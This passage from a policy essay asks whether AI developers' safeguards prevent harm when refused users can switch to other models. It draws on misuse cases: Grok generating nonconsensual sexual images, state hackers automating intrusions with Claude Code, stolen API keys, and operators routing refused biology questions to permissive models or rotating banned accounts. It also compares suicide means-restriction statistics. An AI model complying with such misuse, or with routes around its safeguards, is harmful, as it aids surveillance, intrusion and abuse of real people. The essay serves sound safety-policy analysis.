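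This is probably because Grok removed nearly all the effort. To use a nudify service, someone had to find one, perhaps pay, and upload a photograph. On X, the photograph was already on the screen, the request took a few words, and Grok posted the result publicly, where other users could see it and copy the idea. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes the change in its title. The earlier worked example mostly held the number of attempts fixed and considered a rise from 1,000 to 1,100 when a safeguard disappears, but here attempts seem to have multiplied.

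The same reasoning does not carry over to every offence, because people differ in how much trouble they will take. The figures below are invented:

| Time the easiest available tool requires | People who would still make a sexualised image | People who would still pursue a biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| 30 minutes | 20,000 | 20 |
| 2 weeks | 200 | 15 |

A safeguard that pushes everyone from the ten-second tool to the half-hour one stops 98% of the image-makers and none of the would-be attackers. Those 980,000 people could have got the image elsewhere but didn't bother. Half an hour makes little difference to somebody who expects to spend a year on a weapon, so the safeguard helps against them only if the alternative is worse or takes much longer to set up. The Grok episode therefore doesn't prove that a developer's virus screening still works, and a rival's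 open-weight model is poor evidence that filters on sexual images are pointless.

Real offences are harder to categorise. Indicator mentions Telegram users who swap advice on making convincing fakes. They would presumably have continued without Grok. The easy alternatives can also become easier to use. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X extends well beyond Grok, and quotes a post that asks readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. If an advertisement like that leads to a one-click service, the half hour in the table falls to a minute, and a filter on Grok is less useful.

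### State and criminal hackers on commercial models

Hacking attracts both opportunists and professionals, and the best-known case involves professionals. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) reports that the group used Claude to spy on about 30 targets with little human involvement, and that Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. The security news site SecureWorld (2025) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, automated 80–90% of the work.

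GTG-1002 used Claude and was caught, although it had good reasons to use another model. Chinese companies had published capable open-weight models, a state-backed group could presumably afford the hardware, and running a model on its own servers would not have exposed it to an American company. Quality is one plausible reason for the choice, since AISI found that the open models of the time lagged behind closed ones in cyber ability. Claude Code was also a finished product, whereas an open-weight model needs additional software before it can run an intrusion. The group may also have used open models for parts of the work that Anthropic could not see.

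GTG-1002's choice of Claude is evidence that Claude was better or more convenient for the group. It is only weak evidence of what the group would have done without Claude, so it is little help in estimating the substitution share. If the safeguards had stopped the group on the first day, it might have switched to an open-weight model and succeeded just as often, or slightly less often.

A year later, the users were more varied. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers included suspected Russian state spies, affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, a Chinese team that included two undergraduates, and one French-speaking activist. They used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. By June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks.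 Some of these hackers may therefore have had a comparable alternative and stayed with Claude out of habit or convenience. Anthropic does not state which versions of Opus each group used, so the number who had such an alternative is unknown.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) shows the same preference for commercial services. It describes groups linked to China and North Korea that used Gemini to research software vulnerabilities. It also describes PROMPTSPY, malicious software for Android phones that sends a description of the victim's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and carries out the taps and swipes it gets back. Flash-Lite is small, so an open model could possibly do the same job, but the criminals would have had to run a server for it, and Google's service was already available. Because they relied on that service, Google could disable the accounts and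 other assets behind the operation.

The sellers of Xanthorox, an AI tool available on criminal markets, advertised it as an independent model. Google found in February 2026 that it relied on commercial models, and ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* names Gemini as one of them, combined with open-source tools. The sellers had a strong incentive to use an open-weight model, because no developer could cut off their access, yet they built on services that could ban them. Their advertising suggests that buyers wanted a model no company controlled, but those buyers ended up using commercial AI without knowing it.

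### Where refused users went

Few sources record what a person does after a model refuses a request. Anthropic's 2026 report contains three partial exceptions, two from biology and one involving a rival developer.

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Such work can also serve vaccine development, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. The request came from a platform that let dozens of life scientists use AI models in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Because refusals annoyed customers, the platform's developers had a competitor's model answer whatever Claude would not. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. It later sent biology questions to more permissive models without trying Claude first, but kept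 using Claude to write code and edit research documents.

Those scientists switched without any effort and may not have known it. In the earlier model of substitution, the share who switch is the sum of many individual decisions, each with its own friction. But one intermediary can decide for all its customers at once, which raises the share among them to nearly 100% for any question the other AI model will answer. Whether the safeguard still achieved anything depends on how good that AI model's answers were, and Anthropic neither names nor assesses it.

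A researcher working on highly pathogenic bird flu spent several weeks exchanging thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its more capable models. Anthropic judges that the weaker models provided mainly clerical help, far less than a stronger model would have. In the earlier formula, the safeguard left the researcher with a lower p_alt. Anthropic can't rule out that the researcher took the harder questions to another company's model, so its judgment covers only the help Claude gave.

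In the last case, Anthropic reports that Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, tried to distill Claude Fable's hacking ability before releasing GLM-5.3. Fable's cyber safeguards made the attempt less effective, and Zhipu gave up. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This may help explain how GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview so quickly in building attacks, but Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and outsiders can't verify its account.

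In both the bird flu and the Zhipu cases, one of the alternatives was an older or weaker Claude model. If refused users turn first to a developer's own older products, the developer can strengthen the safeguards on those products or withdraw them, so it partly controls the substitution share. Developers who say "people will just go elsewhere" are usually thinking of their rivals' products.

Many people whom Anthropic bans also come back under another name. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. The earlier model omits this option because it assumes that a blocked user either finds an alternative or goes without. Returning users make the safeguard less effective than it first appears, and they suggest that opening a new account is often easier than switching to another AI model. However, Anthropic sees only the banned users it catches returning,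 so it would get this impression even if most left for good.

### The trade in stolen access

Criminals steal and sell access to commercial models, although anyone can download an open-weight model for free. They usually steal API keys, which are strings of characters that let software use a company's model and charge the use to the key owner's account. ShinyHunters affiliates took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, tracking 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and getting into at least 14 of them. Google describes a related business in which groups automatically open premium accounts and pool them.

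Anthropic lists three benefits of a stolen key that have nothing to do with the model's quality: thieves can sell it, make someone else pay for the computing, and use the owner's name to hide their own. This trade therefore doesn't prove that offenders think commercial models are better.

Cost is a serious alternative explanation. Private hardware for the largest open-weight models is expensive. Hosting companies charge little to run these models, but a stolen API key is even cheaper. The savings add up for a group that runs software agents around the clock. Google's researchers likewise say that groups cycle through free trials to subsidise their operations.

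Secrecy only partly explains why offenders use stolen API keys. A stolen key points investigators to the wrong customer, but the prompts still pass through the developer's computers, where staff can read them. Anthropic found the cases it describes this way. An offender who cared most about secrecy and had the means would run a model privately, so those who use stolen keys either lack the means or consider the risk acceptable. A stolen key does have an advantage over an ordinary account at a hosting company, because the thief doesn't have to register or pay.

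Some thieves may use whichever AI model they find keys for, without comparing it with others. When the Russian-speaking group GTG-50020 broke into a company and found AI keys, it automatically switched its attacks to run on those keys. The resale market for stolen keys also includes buyers who are not offenders. Anthropic does not serve China or Russia, so a buyer there may be a programmer who wants a good assistant, and such demand also affects the price of stolen keys.

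GTG-50020's next project is harder to explain unless the group cared about model quality. It attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all of which failed. The group already had stolen keys for several developers' models, which gave it free computing under someone else's name. It wanted a particular model, to use or to sell. Even if it planned to sell, it must have expected buyers to pay more for a better model than for those already on the market.

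A second group, GTG-50021, sold cheap "Claude" access that actually ran on another AI model, and also stole its customers' login details. Buyers evidently valued the Claude name. Anthropic does not report how many noticed that they were using a different model. If few did, the quality gap on their everyday tasks was probably small, and any premium they paid was probably for Claude's reputation. Offenders who believe an alternative is worse will go to some trouble to avoid it, so reputation can keep the substitution share down for a while even after the models become equally good.

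The trade in stolen access shows that some offenders will commit an additional crime to use a commercial model, but it doesn't show how much of the attraction is the model's ability and how much is free computing. Comparing prices would help separate the two. If criminals paid more for stolen access to a leading closed model than for equally anonymous, prepaid access to a hosted open one, the difference would measure what they think they gain from the closed model. The comparison would have to exclude buyers who only want to get around regional restrictions.

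### Cases involving local models

Clear public cases of network intrusions carried out with open-weight models in 2026 are hard to find, partly because reports often name the attack software but not the model it uses. Google describes a suspected Chinese group that used two such programs, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm. Anyone can download software of this sort and connect it to a closed or an open model, so an investigator can't infer from an open-source tool that the model is open too. Sophos' *AI in the underground* finds criminals advertising AI tools, several of them open source, but its researchers did not check what the tools could do.

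Local models do appear in Anthropic's report, in cases of surveillance and weapons development:

| User | What Claude did | Where a local model came in |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant working for Mali's intelligence service | Designed and wrote software to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | Runs inside the finished system, on the service's own premises |
| Chinese military-industrial researcher | Built software to plan the jamming of air defences | Connected to that software on an internal network |
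| Russian drone developers | Wrote and tested the code for a swarm of attack drones | Was to run on board and help govern the drones' behaviour |

Anthropic does not name these models. They were almost certainly open-weight or derived from open-weight models, because developers of closed models rarely let customers run copies privately.

All three users chose Claude for engineering and planned to use a local model in the finished product. This was probably because a drone may not have an internet connection, and an intelligence service wouldn't want a foreign company to read its files on citizens. The split also fits the models' relative strengths, since writing a complex program takes a more capable model than summarising a phone record. Open and closed models complemented each other here, a possibility Williams and colleagues raise when they suggest that two risky models together may bring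 extra benefit.

The Malian case also shows the limits of a ban. When Anthropic closed the account, the consultant lost his engineering help, but the surveillance platform kept running because he no longer needed Claude for its daily operation. Refusing the work at the beginning might have delayed the platform or lowered its quality.

### What providers can't see

All three of these local models were discovered because their users also had Claude accounts. Someone who works entirely on a private machine never appears in a developer's records. Hosting companies could see some misuse of open-weight models, but the earlier Firefox experiment suggests that they weren't monitoring for it closely.

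Unequal detection can greatly distort estimates of which tools offenders use. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 offenders use AI, developers of closed models detect 20% of the misuse on their services, and outsiders discover 1% of the misuse of local models.

| Offenders who use closed models | Offenders who use local models | Recorded closed cases | Recorded local cases | Closed share of the record |
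|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 120 | 4 | 97% |
| 200 | 800 | 40 | 8 | 83% |

In the second row, four out of five offenders use a local model, yet the record still consists mostly of cases involving closed models. A larger record wouldn't correct this. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, sorted a year of malicious activity on Claude by technique. Their data cover 832 banned accounts, 67.3% of which used AI for attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That percentage describes hackers whom Anthropic caught using Claude, so ten times as many accounts would make the estimate more precise without adding any information about hackers who use something else.

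Investigators who start from the attack avoid part of this problem, because they can find an attack whichever model was used. In the first months of 2026, Google found criminals preparing to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration program. Its researchers had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the attack, partly because the code included a hallucinated severity score. They did not believe the model was Gemini, and they did not identify which model it was. A program written with a downloaded model looks much like one written with a commercial model. The model used by PROMPTSPY was easier to identify because the program contacts Google's servers every time it runs.

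Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic calls its cases notable examples and says they are not typical. It benefits if readers conclude that its safeguards work and that others' are lax, because it sells access to Claude, advocates identity checks for advanced biology and has a commercial dispute with the Chinese developers it accuses of copying. The report also includes failures, such as Claude complying with Chinese security officials over many sessions, which makes it more credible than a list of successes would be.

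A few well-documented cases are enough to establish some conclusions, even if the records are incomplete. Capable offenders sometimes use closed models when free alternatives exist, so a developer can't assume that a determined person has already switched to an open one. Some users do switch after refusals, as the biology platform and Zhipu did, so a developer also can't assume that refused users will give up. And since some offenders combine models, a suspect known to run an open-weight model may also have used a closed one.

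The Grok estimates are more reliable than the rest because CCDH, AI Forensics and The New York Times sampled images that Grok had posted publicly and did not have to rely on xAI's own detection. The estimates leave out what people made privately with the app, so Grok's total output could only be larger. They also don't show how much people were already making in private with other tools.

These records can't show what fraction of hackers prefer closed models, or whether that fraction is falling as open models improve. Anthropic's finding that hackers didn't use Fable or Mythos also doesn't establish that the safeguards on those models deterred them, because access to Mythos was restricted and people who found Fable unhelpful may have taken the same work to a model that nobody monitors.

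The substitution share is the hardest quantity to measure because it requires following people after a developer can no longer see what they do. Computers that police seize would provide a less biased sample. Investigators could find downloaded models, commercial accounts and refused requests on the same machine and put them in order by date, but only for offenders the police had caught.

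## Evidence from other fields on closing one route while others stay open

Airport security, suicide prevention and energy policy have all faced the objection that closing one route only sends people to another. Researchers in these fields can often count the harm whichever route people take, which gives them an advantage over anyone studying AI misuse.

### Metal detectors in airports

American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings fell. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that rates crime-prevention measures, lists airport screening as "Promising" for reducing hijackings. But hijacking counts don't show whether people who gave up on hijacking turned to other kinds of attack.

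Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for those other attacks in quarterly counts of several kinds of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. After the detectors arrived, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats became less common. Kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside, became more common.

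Their method, vector autoregression with intervention analysis, has one equation for each kind of attack:

attacks this quarter = usual level + influence of recent attacks of every kind + policy effect × D + unexplained variation

D is 0 before the policy starts and 1 afterwards. If the policy reduces hijackings and increases kidnappings, the two are substitutes. Every equation includes recent attacks of every kind, so a fall in hijackings can also affect kidnappings some quarters later. The method can therefore distinguish immediate effects from lasting ones.

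Like any before-and-after comparison, the design cannot separate the detectors' effect from that of any other lasting change in early 1973. The data also include only 20 quarters from before the detectors, a short period for establishing what was normal.

Some of the effect was therefore displaced, but the direction of each change doesn't show how much. Suppose that hijackings fall by ten a quarter and other attacks rise by four, so the substitution share is 40%. If the average hijacking would have killed 0.5 people and the average replacement kills one, the detectors prevent five deaths from hijackings but lead to four from other attacks, and 80% of the benefit is lost. These figures are invented, but in an article from the US science funding agency NSF, Sandler concludes that when terrorists bypassed protected facilities and attacked people instead, the human toll was greater even though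 there may have been fewer incidents.

The quality gap here is the difference in harm between a hijacking and the attack that replaces it. Like the gap between two AI models, it can be negative. But the drop in diplomatic incidents suggests that a barrier can also prevent harm it wasn't designed to stop. A barrier can succeed even if it displaces some attacks. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared metal detectors with stronger embassy security, tougher American laws and the US air strike on Libya, and judged the detectors the most successful.

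### Britain's domestic gas

Public-health researchers use "means restriction" for measures that make a method of suicide harder to obtain or less deadly. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* explains that the effect on overall deaths depends on the lethality of the restricted method, the lethality of the person's alternative, and the strength of their intent. These are roughly the same quantities as in the earlier model of AI safeguards. The substitution share is the fraction of people who turn to another method, and the quality gap is the difference in lethality.

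The best-known case is Britain's switch to much less toxic household gas, mostly during the 1960s. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries, including several on this switch. In England and Wales, the rate of suicide by household gas fell by more than four-fifths between 1962–63 and 1970–71, and the overall suicide rate fell by a third.

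Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that suicides by gas fell in every age and sex group as the gas became less toxic, and thought the explanation was probably a simple causal one. He also found that suicides by other methods had generally increased, markedly in some groups. Later accounts sometimes omit this increase. For example, *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* says the British decline occurred without a compensatory increase.

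Other countries changed their gas supply too, with very different results. The last column below is calculated from the rates that Lim and colleagues report:

| Place and period | Overall suicide rate | Change in suicides by other methods for every 100 fewer by gas |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | Down 33% | 8 more |
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | Down 10% | 77 more |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | Up 31% | 251 more |
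| Switzerland, 1954 to 1965 | Down 18% | 115 fewer |

The figures in this column are not substitution shares, because suicide rates also changed for other reasons. In the Netherlands, the rise in suicides by other methods was two and a half times the fall in gas suicides, so most of the rise must have had another cause. In Switzerland, something was evidently reducing suicide in general. Such influences could have made displacement look smaller or larger than it was in Scotland and in England and Wales. The figures also depend on which years are compared. When Lim and colleagues compared the year before the change with a point ten years later, suicides by other methods in England and Wales were 28% higher.

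The other cause may have been unemployment. Kreitman and Platt found in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* that suicides by means other than gas rose and fell closely with unemployment between 1955 and 1980 (a correlation of 0.88). If unemployment was responsible for the increase, little of it came from people switching methods, and the new gas saved more lives than the overall decline in suicides implies. But two series that both trend upwards will correlate even if they are unrelated, and Kreitman and Platt considered the link complex and probably largely indirect.

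Even a perfect count of displaced deaths would not separate the share of people who switch methods from the lethality of the method they switch to. Suppose that half the people who would have used the restricted method switch to one that is a quarter as lethal. For every 100 deaths prevented by the restriction, the other method then causes 12.5. The result is the same if only an eighth switch, but to an equally lethal method. This ambiguity matters for AI because open-weight models keep improving. In the first case, displaced harm could quadruple if the alternative became as lethal as the restricted method, while in the second it would not rise unless more people switched.

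### Substitution across many restrictions

Lim and colleagues also examined whether people switched to other methods after 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides and medicines. Suicides by the restricted means fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000 people, while those by other means hardly changed (a median fall of 0.09). They then fitted a line relating the two changes, expecting a slope of −1 if every prevented death were replaced by a suicide using another method. The slope was −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.14, and they concluded that changes in other methods were coincidental.

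The test is weaker than it looks because the published equation uses the change in suicides by other methods to predict the change in suicides by the restricted method. Suicides by other methods varied much more, for many unrelated reasons, and such noise in a predictor pulls the slope towards zero. Judging from the spreads Lim and colleagues report, complete substitution would have given a slope of roughly −0.16, which is inside their interval. The medians are better evidence against complete substitution, although they don't adjust for existing trends.

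In the newest overview, *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) examined 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies, and rated 12 of the reviews "critically low" in quality. They concluded that bans on highly hazardous pesticides reduced overall suicides as well as pesticide suicides, but found evidence that some people switched to other methods after changes to domestic gas and car exhausts.

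Barriers at bridges and similar sites may be the closest match to a safeguard on one AI model, because they protect one place while others stay open. One review that Steeg and colleagues discuss found 86% fewer suicides at the protected sites and 44% more at sites nearby. Lim and colleagues report the net effect as a 28% reduction in suicides by jumping. These figures imply that about two-fifths of the prevented deaths reappeared at other sites. A later analysis of seven studies found "no significant increase" elsewhere, but its central estimate was a 46% increase, with an interval from a 16% decrease to a 154% increase. That result is compatible with the earlier one, because the estimate is too uncertain to rule out displacement.

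*Suicide epidemics* examines the reverse situation, in which a new method becomes widely known. It finds that the overall suicide rate generally rose in the three periods it covers, though by differing amounts. The rate would have stayed the same if people had only switched from other methods. A new option can therefore lead to more attempts, as Grok's image editing appears to have done.

### Limits on painkiller packs

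In September 1998 Britain limited how much paracetamol, a common painkiller, shops could sell in one pack. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007) found that deaths involving the drug in England and Wales averaged 212 a year before the limits and 154 a year afterwards, but found little evidence that the limits caused the drop. Buckley and Gunnell (2007) cite these figures in a commentary on the study, *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*

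Morgan and colleagues doubted that limiting pack sizes had reduced paracetamol deaths, because deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants had fallen in a similar way. Aspirin is a poor comparison, since the government limited its pack size too. Antidepressants are a better one, because they were available only on prescription and the limits didn't apply to them. If deaths involving antidepressants fell just as much, a general decline in fatal poisoning might explain both falls.

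Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, followed deaths until the end of 2009 and compared them with a projection of the earlier trend. Lim and colleagues cite a 43% reduction in paracetamol suicides from this study. The comparison shows that the trend changed but can't by itself identify the cause, so it doesn't fully answer Morgan and colleagues. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol in the United Kingdom* reports that Scotland didn't see the same benefits.

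Displacement is even harder to establish here. Lim and colleagues estimate that suicides by other means changed by −2% over the five years after the limits, with an interval from −6% to +2%. Before the limits there were 149 paracetamol suicides a year and about 4,700 by other means, and their comparison implies about 60 fewer paracetamol suicides a year. If all 60 deaths had instead occurred by other means, suicides by those means would have risen by only 1.3%, which is within the interval. The data are compatible with both no displacement and complete displacement. A developer trying to detect one safeguard's effect in national fraud figures would probably have the same difficulty.

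### Coal left in the ground

An American court has ruled directly on the claim that other suppliers will fully replace whatever one supplier withholds. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases federal land for mining, decided to offer four coal leases in Wyoming that would extend the life of two mines. These mines produced 230 million tons of coal a year, about a fifth of the US total. Burning that much would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of total US emissions in 2008. BLM reported that refusing the leases would make no appreciable difference to national emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal.

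E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* describes this "perfect substitution" theory as a recurring agency argument. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected it on two grounds in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017).

The Bureau of Land Management had no evidence that other mines would make up for the lost coal. It had not examined whether they could fill so large a gap, or at what price. One of its main sources, a government energy forecast, even predicted that Americans would burn less coal if the price rose.

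The assumption was also irrational, because BLM itself had written that replacement coal would probably cost more. A higher coal price makes gas, nuclear and renewable power more competitive, so power companies would burn somewhat less coal. BLM replied that growing demand for electricity would outweigh this effect. But demand would grow with or without the leases, so it can't eliminate the difference in coal use between the two cases.

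Wyoming argued more persuasively that neighbouring mines in the same low-cost region would replace the coal, so the price would not rise. The Tenth Circuit rejected this argument because BLM had never made that finding. Under the ruling, as under foreign availability rules in export control, asserting that alternatives exist is not enough. The court did not require BLM to use a particular economic model, and it left the leases in place while the agency redid its analysis. US environmental law even allowed BLM to choose the more harmful option if it disclosed rational reasons.

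The court did not estimate how much of the coal other suppliers would replace. Economists calculate this from how much more the remaining suppliers produce and how much less buyers use when the price rises. The forecast that BLM relied on gives a rough figure for the buyers' response. In a scenario with high mining and transport costs, the price of coal in 2030 was 52% higher than in the main forecast and consumption was 16% lower, a drop of about 0.3% for each 1% increase in price.

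The suppliers' response has to be assumed here. Suppose total production is 100 units, the two mines close and remove 20, and the remaining mines produce 1% more for each 1% increase in price. If p is the price increase, the market balances when:

80 × (1 + p) = 100 × (1 − 0.3p)

This gives a price increase of about 18% and total production of 94.5. Other mines have replaced 14.5 of the 20 missing units, or 73%. The result depends heavily on the assumed response:

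| Extra output from other mines per 1% increase in price | Price increase | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 29% | 57% |
| 1% | 18% | 73% |
| 3% | 7% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% |

The share replaced is the substitution share, and the quality gap is the difference in damage per ton. BLM described the replacement coal as having a greater environmental impact. In the row with 73% replacement, refusing the leases would make things worse only if the replacement coal did more than about 38% more damage per ton. The climate benefit is also smaller than it would appear from the drop in coal use alone, because some of the replacement power comes from gas, which also produces emissions.

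### What carries over to AI

The coal calculation applies least well to AI. Other mines replace only part of the missing coal because each extra ton costs more to mine. Anyone can copy an open-weight model at almost no cost, and a few thousand offenders blocked elsewhere won't make a company that hosts one raise its prices. On price alone, AI belongs in the bottom row of the table. If replacement is still incomplete, friction must be the reason. The court's demand for evidence remains sensible, but its economic reason for expecting partial replacement mostly doesn't apply to AI.

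Restricting access to a means of suicide works partly by delaying people. According to *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, suicidal crises are usually short and people often prefer a particular method, so a delay may last until the danger has passed. People who switch to a less lethal method are more likely to survive. Delay may also stop someone from making a sexualised image on a whim, but the low rates of switching found in some of these studies would be a poor guide to a biological attack planned over many months.

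Organised groups are more like the terrorists Enders and Sandler studied. Enders explains in the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* that such groups economise on scarce resources much as businesses do, and turn to similar attacks when one kind requires more resources. Ransomware gangs and state hackers probably do the same. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) notes that defensive measures can increase the resources an attack requires or lower its chance of success. If a group can pay a hosting company a few dollars for an equally good model, a developer's refusals have little effect on either the resources required or the chance of success.

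These measures also differ from a single developer's safeguards in coverage. Metal detectors went into airports across the country, and Britain changed the gas in nearly every home. Lim and colleagues suggest that changes to domestic gas worked more reliably than catalytic converters, which manufacturers fitted only to new cars, because the gas changes were broader and faster. A developer that protects its own model is like a single airport with detectors. Nationwide measures are therefore better evidence of what safeguards could achieve if all developers adopted them than of what one company achieves alone.

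A substitute is also easier to reuse when it is software. A terrorist group that turns from hijacking to kidnapping has to plan each kidnapping separately, but someone who gets an open-weight model running can use it for every later attempt.

Researchers could still borrow the methods. If a developer strengthened or removed a safeguard on a known date, researchers could check whether the total amount of a harm across all models changed afterwards. This might work for sexualised images on public platforms, where there are many cases and the effect could be large. It can't work for mass-casualty biological attacks, which are so rare that there is no series of cases to analyse.
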